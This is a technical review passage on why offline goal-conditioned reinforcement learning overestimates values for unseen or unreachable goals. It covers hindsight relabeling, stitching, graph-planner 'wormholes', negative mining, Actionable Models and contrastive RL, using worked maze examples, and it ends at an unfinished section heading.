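# Inflated value estimates for unseen goals in offline goal-conditioned reinforcement learning

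## Agents that learn to reach goals from fixed data, and what counts as an unseen goal

Offline goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a simulated robot, to reach whatever goal a user names, using only recordings of past behaviour. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the actions that earn the most reward over time. "Goal-conditioned" means that the agent receives the goal as an extra input and that its reward depends only on reaching it. "Offline" means that the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try out actions during training. The recordings need no labels. A robot arm pushing blocks around more or less at random produces usable data, because every arrangement it makes can serve as an example of a goal reached.

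Most methods learn a goal-conditioned value function V(s, g), which scores how quickly the agent can get from a state s to a goal g. The agent then favours actions that lead to higher scores. For many pairs of state and goal, the recordings contain no route from one to the other, and the learned score is often much too high. An agent that follows such a score heads for a goal it cannot reach or tries to take a shortcut that does not exist. Lowering doubtful scores can correct this, but it also makes the agent stop pursuing some goals that it could have reached.

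### The decision problem and its value scales

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), the field's standard benchmark since late 2024, defines the problem using a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and a rule p(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. The dataset is a collection of trajectories, which are alternating sequences of states and actions without rewards. A state describes the whole situation. In the benchmark's ant mazes, it is 29 numbers, two for the robot's position on the floor and the rest for its body. A goal is also a state. From the dataset, the agent has to learn a policy π(a | s, g), a rule for choosing actions given the current state and the goal, that gets from any state to any other in as few steps as possible. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*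 (2026) describes the difficulty as a combination of two problems, the caution that offline learning demands and the sparse rewards and recursive structure of goal-reaching, where a route to a distant goal consists of routes to nearer ones.

Two reward conventions are common. Under the first, the agent receives −1 for every step until it reaches the goal and 0 once it is there. Under the other, it receives 1 on arrival and 0 before that. A discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, shrinks each later reward a little more than the one before. If the world is deterministic and the shortest route takes d steps, the best possible value works out to

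−(1 − γ^d) / (1 − γ) under the −1 convention, and γ^d under the 1/0 convention.

The number d is the temporal distance from the state to the goal. With γ = 0.99 the two scales look like this:

| Steps to the goal | −1 per step | 1 on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | 0.990 |
| 10 | −9.6 | 0.904 |
| 50 | −39.5 | 0.605 |
| 200 | −86.6 | 0.134 |
| 1,000 | −99.996 | 0.00004 |
| never | −100 | 0 |

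The two scales carry the same information, since subtracting 1 from the right-hand figure and multiplying by 100 gives the left-hand figure. Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *GTRL*, point out that the 1/0 value can also be read as a probability. If every step had a 1% chance of ending the episode, γ^d would be the chance of reaching the goal before the episode ended. *Actionable Models* (2021), which covers learning robot skills offline from images, likewise treats the value as the probability that the future will look like the goal.

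Because value depends on distance, an inflated value implies a distance that is too short. A value of −39.5 for an unreachable goal, for example, implies that it is 50 steps away. The table also shows that values for distant goals are close together. The longest ant-maze tasks in OGBench take about 1,000 steps and the longest humanoid ones about 3,000, and for these Park and colleagues raise γ to 0.995, which lowers the minimum value to −200. A goal 1,000 steps away then has a value of about −198.7. Even a perfectly accurate value function would separate this goal from an unreachable one by only 1.3 points, so overestimating the unreachable goal's value by two points would make it look closer.

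### Learning values from recordings

Trajectories come without goals, so training needs a rule for assigning them afterwards. Hindsight relabeling takes a state that a trajectory did reach and treats it as if it had been the goal. Park, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *HIQL*, a method with one policy for choosing subgoals and another for reaching them, sample the goal for each recorded state in three ways when they train the value function, and OGBench keeps the same proportions:

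- with probability 0.2, the current state itself, whose value is 0 by definition;
- with probability 0.5, a later state on the same trajectory, with the gap drawn from a geometric distribution that averages 100 steps at γ = 0.99 (cut off where the trajectory ends);
- with probability 0.3, a state drawn uniformly from the whole dataset.

Let α be the share of random goals, here 0.3, with the remaining 1 − α drawn from the state's own trajectory. (OGBench uses α for the coefficients that govern how a policy follows its values.) *Beyond Success Rates* (Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer, 2026) compares four algorithms under one set-up, and only two use this mixture. A contrastive method takes later states on the trajectory as positive examples and other states in the training batch as negative ones. A distance-based method draws random goals and treats only single recorded steps as examples of nearness.

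Random goals matter because each trajectory covers only a small share of the states in the dataset. A typical maze dataset in OGBench holds a million transitions in 1,000 trajectories of 1,000 steps. Of its roughly one trillion ordered pairs of states, about 500 million, or one in 2,000, have the goal later on the same trajectory. In the datasets built to test stitching, which have 5,000 trajectories of 200 steps, the figure is one in 10,000. So when the sampler draws a random goal, the trajectory containing the current state almost never shows how to reach it.

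How, then, can such a goal have a value at all? Waiting to see how the trajectory ends works only for goals on that trajectory. Bootstrapping, also called temporal-difference learning, instead computes a target from the learner's own estimate one step further on:

target for V(s, g) = r(s, g) + γ V(s′, g)

where r is the reward and s′ the next recorded state. One step short of the goal, under the −1 convention, the target is −1 + 0.99 × 0 = −1. Two steps short it is −1 + 0.99 × (−1) = −1.99, and three steps short it is −2.97. Correct values spread backwards from the goal, one step per update.

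This also makes it possible to join parts of different trajectories into a route that nobody recorded, which is called stitching. Suppose one trajectory passes through a junction and continues east, and another starts at the junction and runs south. The southern trajectory establishes a good value for getting from the junction to the southern end. When the sampler draws the southern end as a random goal for states on the eastern trajectory, bootstrapping carries that value back from the junction to the states before it. OGBench stresses that stitching helps even when every trajectory is flawless. For example, an arm that has seen only perfect moves of single blocks can still learn to move two in a row.

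The drawback of this method is that it depends on its own estimates. Che (2025) notes in *A Tutorial*, an introduction to the theory of offline learning, that a learner compounds its errors over many steps when it regresses towards estimated values instead of the observed values used in supervised learning. A goal T steps away needs on the order of T such updates, and Chowdhury and colleagues observe that each update inherits the error of the one before. If a chain of recorded steps leads to the goal, at least the value at the far end of the chain is based on an observation. Without such a chain, every estimate depends on another estimate, ending in a value that no observation has fixed.

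The value should reflect the best move out of a state, but the recordings contain both good and bad moves. Expectile regression handles this with an asymmetric squared error. Let x be the target minus the current estimate. The loss is |κ − 1| x² when x is negative and κ x² otherwise, for some κ between 0.5 and 1. With κ = 0.9, the usual OGBench setting, the loss is nine times as large for an estimate that is too low as for one that is too high by the same amount. If the recordings show two moves from a state equally often, one with target −10 and the other with −20, ordinary regression gives the average, −15. Expectile regression gives −13 at κ = 0.7 and −11 at κ = 0.9, and it approaches −10 as κ approaches 1. It can therefore approximate the maximum without evaluating any move that is missing from the data.

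For single-task problems, this method is called implicit Q-learning. Nearly every comparison in the field includes its goal-conditioned versions, GCIQL and GCIVL. GCIQL learns both V and Q(s, a, g), the value of taking action a first. GCIVL learns only V and uses the next state in place of the action. This is safe in deterministic environments but overestimates values when transitions are random.

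### From values to actions

GCIVL extracts its policy from the value function by advantage-weighted regression. The policy imitates the recorded actions, with each action weighted by the exponential of how much it raised the value, exp(β [V(s′, g) − V(s, g)]), where the temperature β is 10 in OGBench. For a goal 50 steps away, a step in the right direction raises the value by about 0.61 and gets a weight of about 450, while a step in the wrong direction gets a weight of about 0.002. Overestimating V(s′, g) by 1 would multiply the weight by e¹⁰, or roughly 22,000. Implementations commonly cap the weights, which limits the influence of any one transition but does not correct their ranking.

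In OGBench, GCIQL mostly uses a different rule. It trains the policy to raise Q(s, a, g) directly, with an imitation term that keeps the policy's actions close to recorded ones.

The true signal is weak for distant goals. One correct step toward a goal d steps away increases the value by γ^(d−1). At γ = 0.99, this is 0.91 for a goal 10 steps away and 0.007 for one 500 steps away. The HIQL paper argues that small errors therefore drown out the signal when the goal is far away, and addresses this by picking nearby subgoals first.

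Policies usually train on a narrower range of goals than values do. For most datasets, Park and colleagues found it best to sample the policy's goals only from later states on the same trajectory. The exceptions were the stitching datasets, where half the goals were random, and the exploratory datasets, where all were. They call this result unsatisfying because a policy trained only on same-trajectory goals can reach goals on other trajectories only through the generalisation of its neural network. Training the policy on narrower goals also makes success rate a poor measure of value quality. In tests by Töpperwien and colleagues on a manipulation task with several objects, the distance-based method ranked later states on the trajectory above random goals more reliably than GCIQL did, but its best success rate was 22% against GCIQL's 87%. Evidence about inflation therefore has to come from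 the values themselves, since an agent can fail with well-ordered values or succeed with partly wrong ones.

### Unseen actions, and why goals make it worse

Offline reinforcement learning can inflate value estimates even for a single task. The textbook bootstrapping target is the reward plus the highest Q-value over all actions available in the next state. Some of those actions never occur in that state in the data, and the network sometimes overestimates their values. Taking the maximum selects those overestimates. An online agent would try the action, do badly, and correct the estimate, but an offline agent can't try it, so the error remains.

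*Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Shan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often policies trained against such estimates choose actions outside a reference region meant to contain about 95% of a purely imitating policy's actions. The imitating policy chose actions outside the region 6.8% of the time, compared with 31.3% for a policy trained by advantage weighting and 16.8% for one trained to raise Q directly with an imitation term. The actions outside the region also tended to have higher learned values, which is consistent with policies drifting towards actions whose values are overestimated.

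The best-known remedy, conservative Q-learning (2020), adds a penalty to the training loss that lowers Q-values on actions the policy might choose and raises them on actions in the data. Lin and colleagues varied the strength of this penalty in a goal-conditioned version on a task with two cubes. The share of unfamiliar actions was lowest at a strength of 2, but success peaked at 10. Above 10, success fell and the actions became no more familiar. They suspect that a heavy penalty pushes all the values so close together that good actions no longer stand out, though the experiment does not isolate that cause.

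Expectile regression avoids the penalty by never evaluating actions that are missing from the data. Lin and colleagues go further by training the policy only to imitate the data. When acting, the policy proposes several actions and the value function picks one. Across 30 goal-conditioned tasks, this raised the average success rate with an implicit Q-learning critic from 47.9% to 68.5%. The large gain suggests that much of the trouble in practice comes from turning values into a policy.

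Neither device protects against the error that goals introduce. In the goal-conditioned target r(s, g) + γV(s′, g), the next state s′ and the action that led to it come from the data, and so does a randomly sampled goal g. But the data may contain both s′ and g many times and still contain no trajectory from s′ to g. The pair is then unfamiliar even though the action is not, so a rule that checks only the action does not exclude it. Random goal sampling deliberately includes such pairs in training, because bootstrapping could not stitch without them. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) lists as a known weakness of GCIQL and GCIVL that they can overestimate the values of pairs the data leave unconnected, and attributes this to the optimism of expectile regression.

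### Five meanings of "unseen"

Papers call several different things unseen, and a remedy that is right for one of them can be harmful for another. These are the kinds of pair worth keeping apart:

- **In-trajectory pair:** the goal occurs later on the same recorded trajectory as the state. This is the familiar baseline.
- **Connected cross-trajectory pair:** no single trajectory runs from the state to the goal, but a chain of recorded transitions from several trajectories does.
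- **Unconnected pair:** both states are in the data and no chain of recorded transitions leads from one to the other.
- **Out-of-data goal:** the goal is a possible state of the world that never appears in the dataset.
- **Impossible goal:** no policy whatever could reach the goal from the state in question.

A small maze illustrates all of them. Each letter is a cell, lines are walls, and the agent can step in any direction not blocked by a wall.

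```
+-----------------------+
| A   B   C   D   E   F |
+-------+   +-----------+
        | H |   +-------+
        | J |   | X   Y |
        | K |   +-------+
        +---+
```

The dataset has four trajectories: A→B→C→D, C→H→J, E→F and X→Y. Someone placed the agent inside the sealed room to make the fourth one. Starting from A, with γ = 0.99 and −1 per step, the cases are:

| Goal | Kind of pair | Chain in the data? | True distance | True value |
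|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | in-trajectory | yes, one trajectory | 3 | −2.97 |
| J | connected cross-trajectory | yes, joined at C | 4 | −3.94 |
| F | unconnected | no | 5 | −4.90 |
| K | out-of-data | no | 5 | −4.90 |
| Y | impossible, and unconnected | no | none | −100 |

Goals F and Y both appear in the dataset, but no sequence of recorded steps leads from A to either one. F is five steps from A, through an opening between D and E that no recorded trajectory uses, whereas Y is behind a wall. A learner that assigns both goals a value of −100 is right about Y but wrongly treats F as unreachable, while one that assigns both −4.90 reaches F but sends the agent into the wall when the goal is Y.

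A goal can therefore be unconnected in the data but reachable in the world. The dataset contains ten cells, which make 90 ordered pairs of different cells. Eleven pairs are in-trajectory, four more are connected by stitching at C, and the other 75 are unconnected. The agent could still reach the goal in 43 of the unconnected pairs, many of which are recorded routes in reverse. For example, no recording goes from D back to A, so that pair is unconnected even though the two cells are three steps apart on the same trajectory. A penalty on every unconnected pair would be correct for 32 pairs and wrong for 43. The proportions in a real dataset depend on the layout and how thoroughly the recordings cover it, but such a penalty would still wrongly lower the values of some reachable goals.

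To estimate the value of goal F correctly, the network has to predict what happens when the agent steps right at D. The recordings never show that step at D, though they do show it at A, B, C and E. A network that generalises from those examples will correctly predict that the step leads to E. If there were a wall between D and E, the same generalisation would produce the same high value, which would then be wrong. Generalising beyond the recordings therefore produces both the useful estimates and the inflated ones.

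Che describes a condition from offline learning theory, single-policy coverage, that closely matches this picture. It requires the data to include, with reasonable frequency, the situations and actions that one particular policy would encounter. In a deterministic world, a pair is connected when some goal-reaching policy meets this condition at least minimally, because the data contain every step that policy needs. If no goal-reaching policy meets it, the pair is unconnected and the theory offers no guarantee either way, but that is not a reason to believe the goal is out of reach.

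Even the distinction between connected and unconnected pairs is unclear in real tasks. Two trajectories can pass through the same state in a ten-cell maze, but an ant robot described by 29 numbers, or a humanoid described by 69, practically never repeats a state. Whether two trajectories meet then depends on how similar two states must be to count as the same, and OGBench measures success in the mazes by position alone, ignoring pose. Any method that treats unconnected pairs differently has to estimate which pairs those are, and *Dual Advantage Fields* names reliance on this estimate as a limitation of the best-known penalty of that type.

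OGBench's button puzzles include both reachable and unreachable unseen goals. Pressing one button in a grid can change others, and the agent has to produce a given configuration. With 4 × 6 buttons of two states each, there are about 16.8 million configurations, and Park and colleagues calculate that every one is reachable from every other. The dataset has five million transitions, so it must omit more than two thirds of these reachable configurations. In the 4 × 4 version, some configurations are impossible from the starting position, so a configuration missing from that dataset may be either reachable or impossible. OGBench uses only solvable test goals in the puzzles, which is sensible for measuring skill. An agent that gives up on a reachable goal therefore scores lower, but the score doesn't directly measure whether the agent would pursue an impossible one.

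## Up to 2021: Falsely short distances and the first training on invented failures

### One network for every goal

Early systems that learned about many goals kept a separate value function for each. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, proposed a single network V(s, g) that takes the goal as an input, so it can estimate values for goals it never trained on. They arranged known values in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal. They then found a short vector for every row and column so that multiplying a row's vector by a column's vector reproduced the entry, and trained two networks to output those vectors. The products also fill in missing entries, including values for states and goals that never occurred together in training.

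In their first two tests, Schaul and colleagues supplied the network with the true values. In a small grid world, a network trained on half of the possible goals gave useful policies for the other half. A harder test used a maze of four rooms with training goals in only three. The policy scored 24% (±8) on goals in the fourth room, on a scale from 0% for random behaviour to 100% for optimal behaviour. When the network had to bootstrap from its own estimates, training tended to become unstable. Tying the output to a power of γ stabilised training, and the network then generalised well as long as it trained on about a quarter of all state-goal pairs. A quarter of the trillion pairs in a typical maze dataset would be 250 billion, far more than any practical training run updates.

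Schaul and colleagues judged the network by its squared error and by the quality of the resulting policy. Neither measure distinguishes overestimates from underestimates.

### Shortcuts that do not exist

The direction of the error began to matter once planners used learned values as distances. In *Search on the Replay Buffer*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2019) trained an agent to navigate simulated houses from images. Every step gave a reward of −1 with no discounting, so the value of a state was minus the number of steps to the goal. Their method stores 1,000 past observations as the nodes of a graph and links two of them if the predicted distance is less than three steps. A shortest-path search finds a route, and the goal-conditioned policy walks to the first waypoint on it. The agent reached goals up to 20 steps away about 90% of the time, while the success of competing methods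 fell quickly with distance.

A thousand observations make almost a million ordered pairs, and training does not cover all of them. If the network gives one pair in 10,000 a falsely short distance, the graph contains about 100 false links, and the search will favour them because they make routes look shorter. A distance that is too long does much less harm, since the search can usually find another route. Eysenbach and colleagues call the false links "wormholes", because the plan relies on the agent being able to "teleport" between distant places. They attribute them to inaccurate predictions for state-goal pairs the network has not seen. The problem occurred even though their agent trained online for a million steps.

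Their main remedy was to train three value networks on the same data, each with its own weights, and combine the predicted distances. The networks learn similar distances for familiar pairs but make different mistakes on unfamiliar ones, so the same false shortcut is unlikely to appear in all three. This raised success by 10–20% for goals at least 10 steps away. Averaging the three distances worked as well as taking the largest, which is the more pessimistic choice. When the researchers let the networks share their image-processing layers to save time, the predictions became highly correlated and the false shortcuts remained, which suggests that the improvement depended on the networks making independent errors.

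Unreachable goals caused a separate problem, because their true value under this reward is minus infinity, which a network cannot output. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore had the network predict probabilities over bins for different numbers of steps, with a last bin for everything beyond a maximum. Without the bins, the agent did worse than a random policy.

The results were also sensitive to the cutoff on link length. If it is too low, the search finds no route, and if it is too high, more underestimated distances get into the graph. No cutoff can exclude a wormhole whose predicted length is below it. Pessimism can also remove real links. If the planner uses the largest of three predictions, a real two-step link disappears from the graph as soon as one network predicts three steps or more.

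### Pairs labelled as far apart

Shah, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *ViNG*, used a similar planner on an outdoor wheeled robot and trained it offline, on 40 hours of recordings made more than ten months earlier. Their network takes two camera images and predicts how many steps separate them, up to a maximum of 50. At first they trained it only on in-trajectory pairs, for which the recording gives the number of steps, and it performed poorly. They suspected that this was because building the graph requires comparing images from different trajectories, and the network had never seen such pairs.

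They therefore added pairs of images from different trajectories and labelled each pair with the maximum distance, 50. They call this negative mining and describe it as critical to their results. In the field tests, only their system reached goals more than 40 metres away.

Nobody had measured those distances of 50, and some must be wrong. In the ten-cell maze of the previous section, one recording runs from A through B and C to D, and another runs from C through H to J. Negative mining would label B and H as 50 steps apart, although they are two steps apart. This probably does little harm overall, because most pairs of images drawn from 40 hours of driving are far apart. But the wrong labels fall on nearby pairs from different recordings, which a planner needs for joining those recordings.

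Falsely short distances and training on invented failures both persisted in later work. *Lifelong Topological Visual Navigation* (2021) identifies false links as a common cause of failure for planners of this type. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Visual Navigation* (2022) describes two places hundreds of metres apart that get a small learned distance because the robot faces a white wall in both. It uses satellite positioning to reject any link longer than 100 metres. *VLD* (2025) still relies on negative mining, because without it the network's predictions for unrelated scenes drift to an uncertain middle value.

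### A dataset with no failures

Eysenbach and Levine also co-wrote *Actionable Models* (2021), in which the invented examples are individual actions instead of pairs of images. The goal is to train a robot arm to produce the result shown in a camera image, using only recordings of earlier work.

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) popularized hindsight relabeling as a way to give agents that learn online more successes. As *Universal Value Density Estimation for Imitation Learning and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out, an agent that pursues random goals and is rewarded only for reaching them rarely receives any reward. Relabeling supplies the successes, and an online agent still collects failures because it regularly tries for a goal and misses. An offline agent with relabeled data has only successes, so it has no examples of actions that fail to reach a goal.

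Such data do little to constrain the network. The paper uses the 1/0 reward, and the step that reaches the goal has a value of 1. A network could ignore the action and output γ^(k−1) whenever the goal lies k steps later on the trajectory. If no state-goal pair occurs twice, this network fits every relabeled example exactly, but it rates all actions in a state equally and so gives the robot no basis for choosing among them. A network that uses the action can fit the data just as well and still rate some untried action above the recorded one.

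### Training on actions presumed to fail

*Actionable Models* supplies the missing failures by assumption. Let ã be an action for which the dataset contains no evidence that it leads from s to g. The method presumes that after ã the robot ends up somewhere other than g, so that Q(s, ã, g) = 0. In reality the robot might well recover, for example by reaching slightly to the left and correcting on the next step. The method counts on recoveries only where the recordings contain them. During training it draws such actions and pushes their values towards zero:

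loss = average over recorded steps (s, a, s′) and goals g of { [Q(s, a, g) − y]² + average over ã of [Q(s, ã, g) − 0]² }

where y = 1 if s′ = g, and otherwise y = γ Q(s′, a′, g), with a′ chosen by the policy.

The first term is ordinary bootstrapping on the recorded action, and the second holds the invented failures. The method draws ã with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, ã, g)) by sampling actions uniformly and reweighting them, and it discards any that are too close to the recorded action. The paper reports that untried actions with high values are the most effective negatives, which makes sense because the policy would otherwise choose them. The sampling favors these actions only mildly, since Q lies between 0 and 1 and an action valued at 0.9 is drawn about 2.2 times as often as one valued at 0.1. The squared error puts more emphasis on high values, because its gradient is nine times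 as large at 0.9 as at 0.1.

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues had already used the same sampling rule in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), out of concern about unfamiliar actions in general. Their penalty pushes sampled values down with no fixed target, while the one in *Actionable Models* stops at zero, the value of a goal the robot never reaches. *Actionable Models* also cites the earlier paper as showing that this kind of sampling can keep Q below its true value on unseen actions, but Kumar and colleagues proved something narrower. With the term that raises the values of recorded actions, their bound holds for the policy's average value in a state, not for each action separately. Without that term, the bound covers each action, but the proof requires the penalised actions to have some probability under the policy that recorded the data. *Offline Reinforcement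 Learning* (2020), a tutorial on the wider field, warns that penalties of this family tend to underestimate values too much.

Presuming that untried actions fail can make training undervalue correct ones. No recording in the maze contains a step to the left. For an agent at C with goal A, two cells to the left, "left" therefore counts as an untried action, and training drives its value to zero although it is the correct move.

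A conflict can also arise over actions that the data support. The recording from A to D steps right at C. If the sampler gives that recording the random goal J, "down" can be sampled as a negative, because the filter removes only actions close to the one recorded on that step. But the other recording shows "down" leading to J. Training therefore pulls the same value towards both 0.99 and 0, and minimizing a squared loss gives the weighted average, about 0.5 if both kinds of example are equally common. In a large dataset the successes should dominate, since relabeling assigns J to the trajectory that contains it far more often than random sampling assigns it to another.

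### Goal chaining, step by step

With goals taken only from the same trajectory, the robot can learn only what some single recording accomplished. *Actionable Models* adds a procedure called goal chaining to get further:

1. Take a recorded trajectory and cut it at a random point s_i.
2. Label the piece as a success for reaching s_i, with reward 1.
3. Draw a goal g at random from the whole dataset and label the same piece with that goal too. Nobody knows whether g is reachable from s_i, so set the reward on the last step to the network's own current estimate, Q(s_i, a_i, g).
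4. Add both versions to the training data. Bootstrapping then carries the final reward back to the earlier steps of the piece.

In one recording, a robot arm starts above a block (R), closes its gripper around it (G) and lifts it (H). In another, the arm starts with the block in hand (H), moves over a fixture (M) and sets the block in it (F). Suppose both recordings contain the same action a at H, and γ = 0.9. For goal F, the second recording gives the step from M a value of 1 and the step from H a value of 0.9. When the sampler pairs the first recording with goal F, the last reward is Q(H, a, F) = 0.9, so the step from G gets a value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the step from R gets 0.729. The arm can now go from an untouched block to a block in the fixture, though no recording shows the whole task.

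Next, the sampler pairs the first recording with a goal image X, which shows a similar block in a drawer. The image comes from another scene, and this scene has no drawer. No recording leads from H to X, so nothing in the data sets the value of that pair. If the network rates it at 0.6 because X resembles F, chaining treats the 0.6 exactly as it treated the 0.9:

| Step from | Value for F (block in fixture) | Value for X (drawer in another scene) | True value for X |
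|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.9, set by the second recording | 0.6, the network's guess | 0 |
| G | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0 |
| R | 0.729 | 0.486 | 0 |

On this scale, X appears to be about eight steps from R. The successful-action part of the loss cannot correct the guess at H, because its target for Q(H, a, X) is the network's own value for Q(H, a, X), so any number satisfies it.

The paper's answer is the penalty on untried actions, which also applies at H for goal X. The paper argues that, without evidence that X is reachable, the values at H will fall and those at G and R will follow. But chaining passes back the estimated value of the recorded action at H, and the sampler deliberately avoids negatives close to that action. The penalty lowers the values of surrounding actions, and the recorded action's value falls only as far as the network generalises from them. This may well happen in practice,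 since nothing in the data holds the value up, but the loss does not guarantee it.

The paper also suggests drawing random goals with high Q-values more often, to waste less training on unreachable ones. That would help if the values were accurate, but unreachable goals with inflated values would also be drawn more often.

### What the robots did

For the simulated experiments, the team trained an expert on each of four tasks (moving a block, stacking, placing an object in a fixture and grasping food items) until every expert succeeded more than 90% of the time. They pooled the recordings of that training and fitted one goal-conditioned Q-function to all of them. They compared four learners:

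- *Actionable Models*, which beat every other learner on all four tasks.
- Goal-conditioned imitation, which copies recorded actions without learning values.
- Q-learning with relabeled successes and no negatives, which learned none of the tasks.
- Q-learning with relabeled successes and random goals labelled as failures, which learned only the block-moving task and did worse there than imitation.

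The last result is relevant to every later attempt to penalise random goals. The paper's explanation is that a random goal in a large dataset often comes from a different scene. The network can easily learn that such a goal is far away, but this does not help it tell a good grasp from a bad one.

The real-robot data were larger and messier, with more than 800,000 episodes from seven arms, equivalent to over six months of continuous operation. The recordings came from policies at every stage of training on 12 tasks, with success rates between 5% and 55%, and none of those policies was pursuing goal images. The team tested each skill in 50 trials. In *Actionable Models* the success rates are:

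| Skill | Full method | Relabeled successes only | Full method without chaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp the object shown, from up to 8 on the table | 92% | 0% | – |
| Move up to 2 objects to within 5 cm of their places | 74% | 0% | – |
| Put an object in a container | 66% | 0% | 8% |

With fifty trials, the margin of error on the 66% is roughly 13 points either way, so the drop to 8% is far too large to be chance. Container placing is the skill most likely to be spread over several recordings, so chaining should matter most there. In a cleaner test in simulation, the team split each fixture-placing recording into a grasping part and a placing part, shuffled the parts and tested the whole task. Performance also dropped sharply there when they turned chaining off.

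These ablations show that invented failures and chaining both help a great deal on such data, but they are weaker evidence about inflation. A success rate of 0% fits the paper's account that the Q-function collapses, but it fits equally well with a network that rates all actions alike without overrating any goal. Measuring Q-values for goals the robot could not reach would distinguish these explanations, but the evaluation reports only success rates. It also doesn't test chaining without invented failures, which would show how much false value the chaining carries back on its own.

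### Goals the test could not include

The test procedure guarantees that every goal is reachable. To make a goal image, the team set the objects in their final positions, photographed the scene, and then moved the objects to random starting positions on the same table. Like OGBench's puzzles, the test measures skill but not whether the robot would pursue a goal it cannot reach.

The goal photographs were new, so they were strictly out-of-data goals, though similar to images in the recordings. The robot also handled silverware, a towel and a rubber cord, none of which appeared in training. The paper presents these as examples, without success rates. They show that the network generalises usefully to some new goals, but they do not show what values it gives to others.

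The training loss applies negatives only with goals from the dataset, so for a goal image outside it, the values of both good and bad actions depend on how the network generalises. If the penalty generalises too widely, the network will assign values near zero to reachable new goals, and if the penalty generalises too little, the values will be inflated again. The paper lists a related limitation, that the goal image has to match the current scene. An image from another scene gives the robot a goal it cannot reach, and the method does not detect this.

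## 2022 and 2023: Values learned by contrast or shaped as distances

*Actionable Models* penalized the values of untried actions, but a recorded action paired with an unreachable goal could still keep an inflated value. Contrastive RL and quasimetric RL, published soon afterwards, have no such penalty. They instead lower the value of every randomly drawn pair of state and goal during training, and only evidence in the recordings raises it again. Pairs that the data never link therefore get low values by default, including some where the agent could have reached the goal.

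### Telling recorded futures from random states

Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the bootstrapped value with a classifier. Its input is a state, an action and a candidate goal, and its task is to tell whether the goal came later on the same trajectory or from a random place in the data. For a positive example, the method picks a recorded step (s, a), draws a time gap from a geometric distribution set by γ, and takes the state that many steps later. For a negative example, it takes a future state of some other recorded step. The score f(s, a, g) is the product of two learned vectors, one for the state and action and one for the goal. Training maximises the average of

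log σ(f(s, a, g⁺)) + log(1 − σ(f(s, a, g⁻)))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns a score into a probability, g⁺ is the positive goal and g⁻ the negative one.

Let p(g | s, a) be how often g follows (s, a) under this sampling, and p(g) how often g turns up at all. For one combination of s, a and g, the objective is p(g | s, a) log σ(f) + p(g) log(1 − σ(f)). Setting its derivative to zero gives σ(f) = p(g | s, a) / (p(g | s, a) + p(g)), which means

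f*(s, a, g) = log [ p(g | s, a) / p(g) ].

A score of zero means that g follows this step no more often than chance. If g never follows, the ratio is zero and the best score is minus infinity.

The logarithm keeps the score of a distant goal on the same trajectory far from that of a goal that never follows, whereas the usual value scales put the two close together. Suppose a dataset holds a million states, each visited once, so that p(g) is one in a million, and γ is 0.99. The best score is then 9.2 for a goal one step ahead, 8.2 for one 100 steps ahead and 4.2 for one 500 steps ahead.

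Since p(g) is the same for every action, the agent can ignore it when choosing an action for a given goal. But p(g) matters if the scores are read as distances. A goal that appears a tenth as often as another gains 2.3 points, as much as it would gain from being 230 steps closer. A planner that compared scores across goals would therefore favour rarely visited places.

### A batch worked by hand

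In practice the method draws no separate negatives. It takes a batch of recorded steps with one future state each and scores every step against every future state, labelling the matching pairs 1 and all the others 0. Take the ten-cell maze from the start of the report, with its trajectories A→B→C→D, C→H→J, E→F and, in the sealed room, X→Y. A batch with one step from each could look like this:

| Recorded step | D | J | F | Y |
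|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C, down | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| E, right | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| X, right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Some of the zeros teach the agent something useful, such as that moving down at C leads away from D. But the top row gives A the same label for Y, F and J, even though Y is impossible, F is only unconnected, and the agent could reach J by joining two recordings.

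Suppose the untrained network scores both J and Y at 2 from A. That corresponds to a probability of 0.88, and the gradient pushes each score down with magnitude 0.88. At a score of −4 the magnitude is still 0.018. The gradient never pushes either score up, because no trajectory through A reaches J or Y, so no batch can contain either pair as a positive. Only generalisation from other pairs can keep the score for J from falling.

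A pair from two different trajectories is therefore always a negative. With 1,024 steps in a batch and 1,000 trajectories in the data, each row has 1,023 negatives, and on average only one of them uses a goal from the row's own trajectory. (This many negatives lowers every best score by log 1,023, or about 6.9, which does not affect the ranking.) *ViNG* made the same assumption when it labelled images from different trajectories as 50 steps apart.

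How much the missing links matter depends on which policy made the recordings. Eysenbach and colleagues show that the score estimates the value of the policy that collected the data, averaged over the goals it was pursuing. If one random walker had produced endless recordings, some walk through A would have turned down at C, and J would have been an ordinary in-trajectory goal. The missing links are a problem when trajectories are short or when each was collected in pursuit of a separate goal.

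The score estimates the recorded behaviour, so if the recorded agent usually wandered for 200 steps between two neighbouring places, the score reflects the wandering. Eysenbach and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that contrastive RL on a fixed dataset amounts to one step of improvement on the policy that collected it. The proof needs a filter that discards some training examples, and they left the filter out of their main experiments because it could hurt performance.

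Eysenbach and colleagues ran the offline tests on the ant mazes of D4RL, an older collection of offline datasets, and added an imitation term to the policy's training. With five critics, contrastive RL scored 48.6 and 54.1 on the two large-maze datasets, against 39.6 and 47.5 for implicit Q-learning and 32.4 and 36.9 for goal-conditioned imitation. It scored highest on five of the six datasets, and implicit Q-learning scored highest on the simplest. They suggest that network capacity may matter more here than bootstrapping. The comparison is loose because the implicit Q-learning scores came from earlier work that did not relabel goals. Still, the results show that a method without bootstrapping can be competitive in a large maze, so either those mazes need little stitching or the network does some of it by generalising.

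### Distances that obey the triangle inequality

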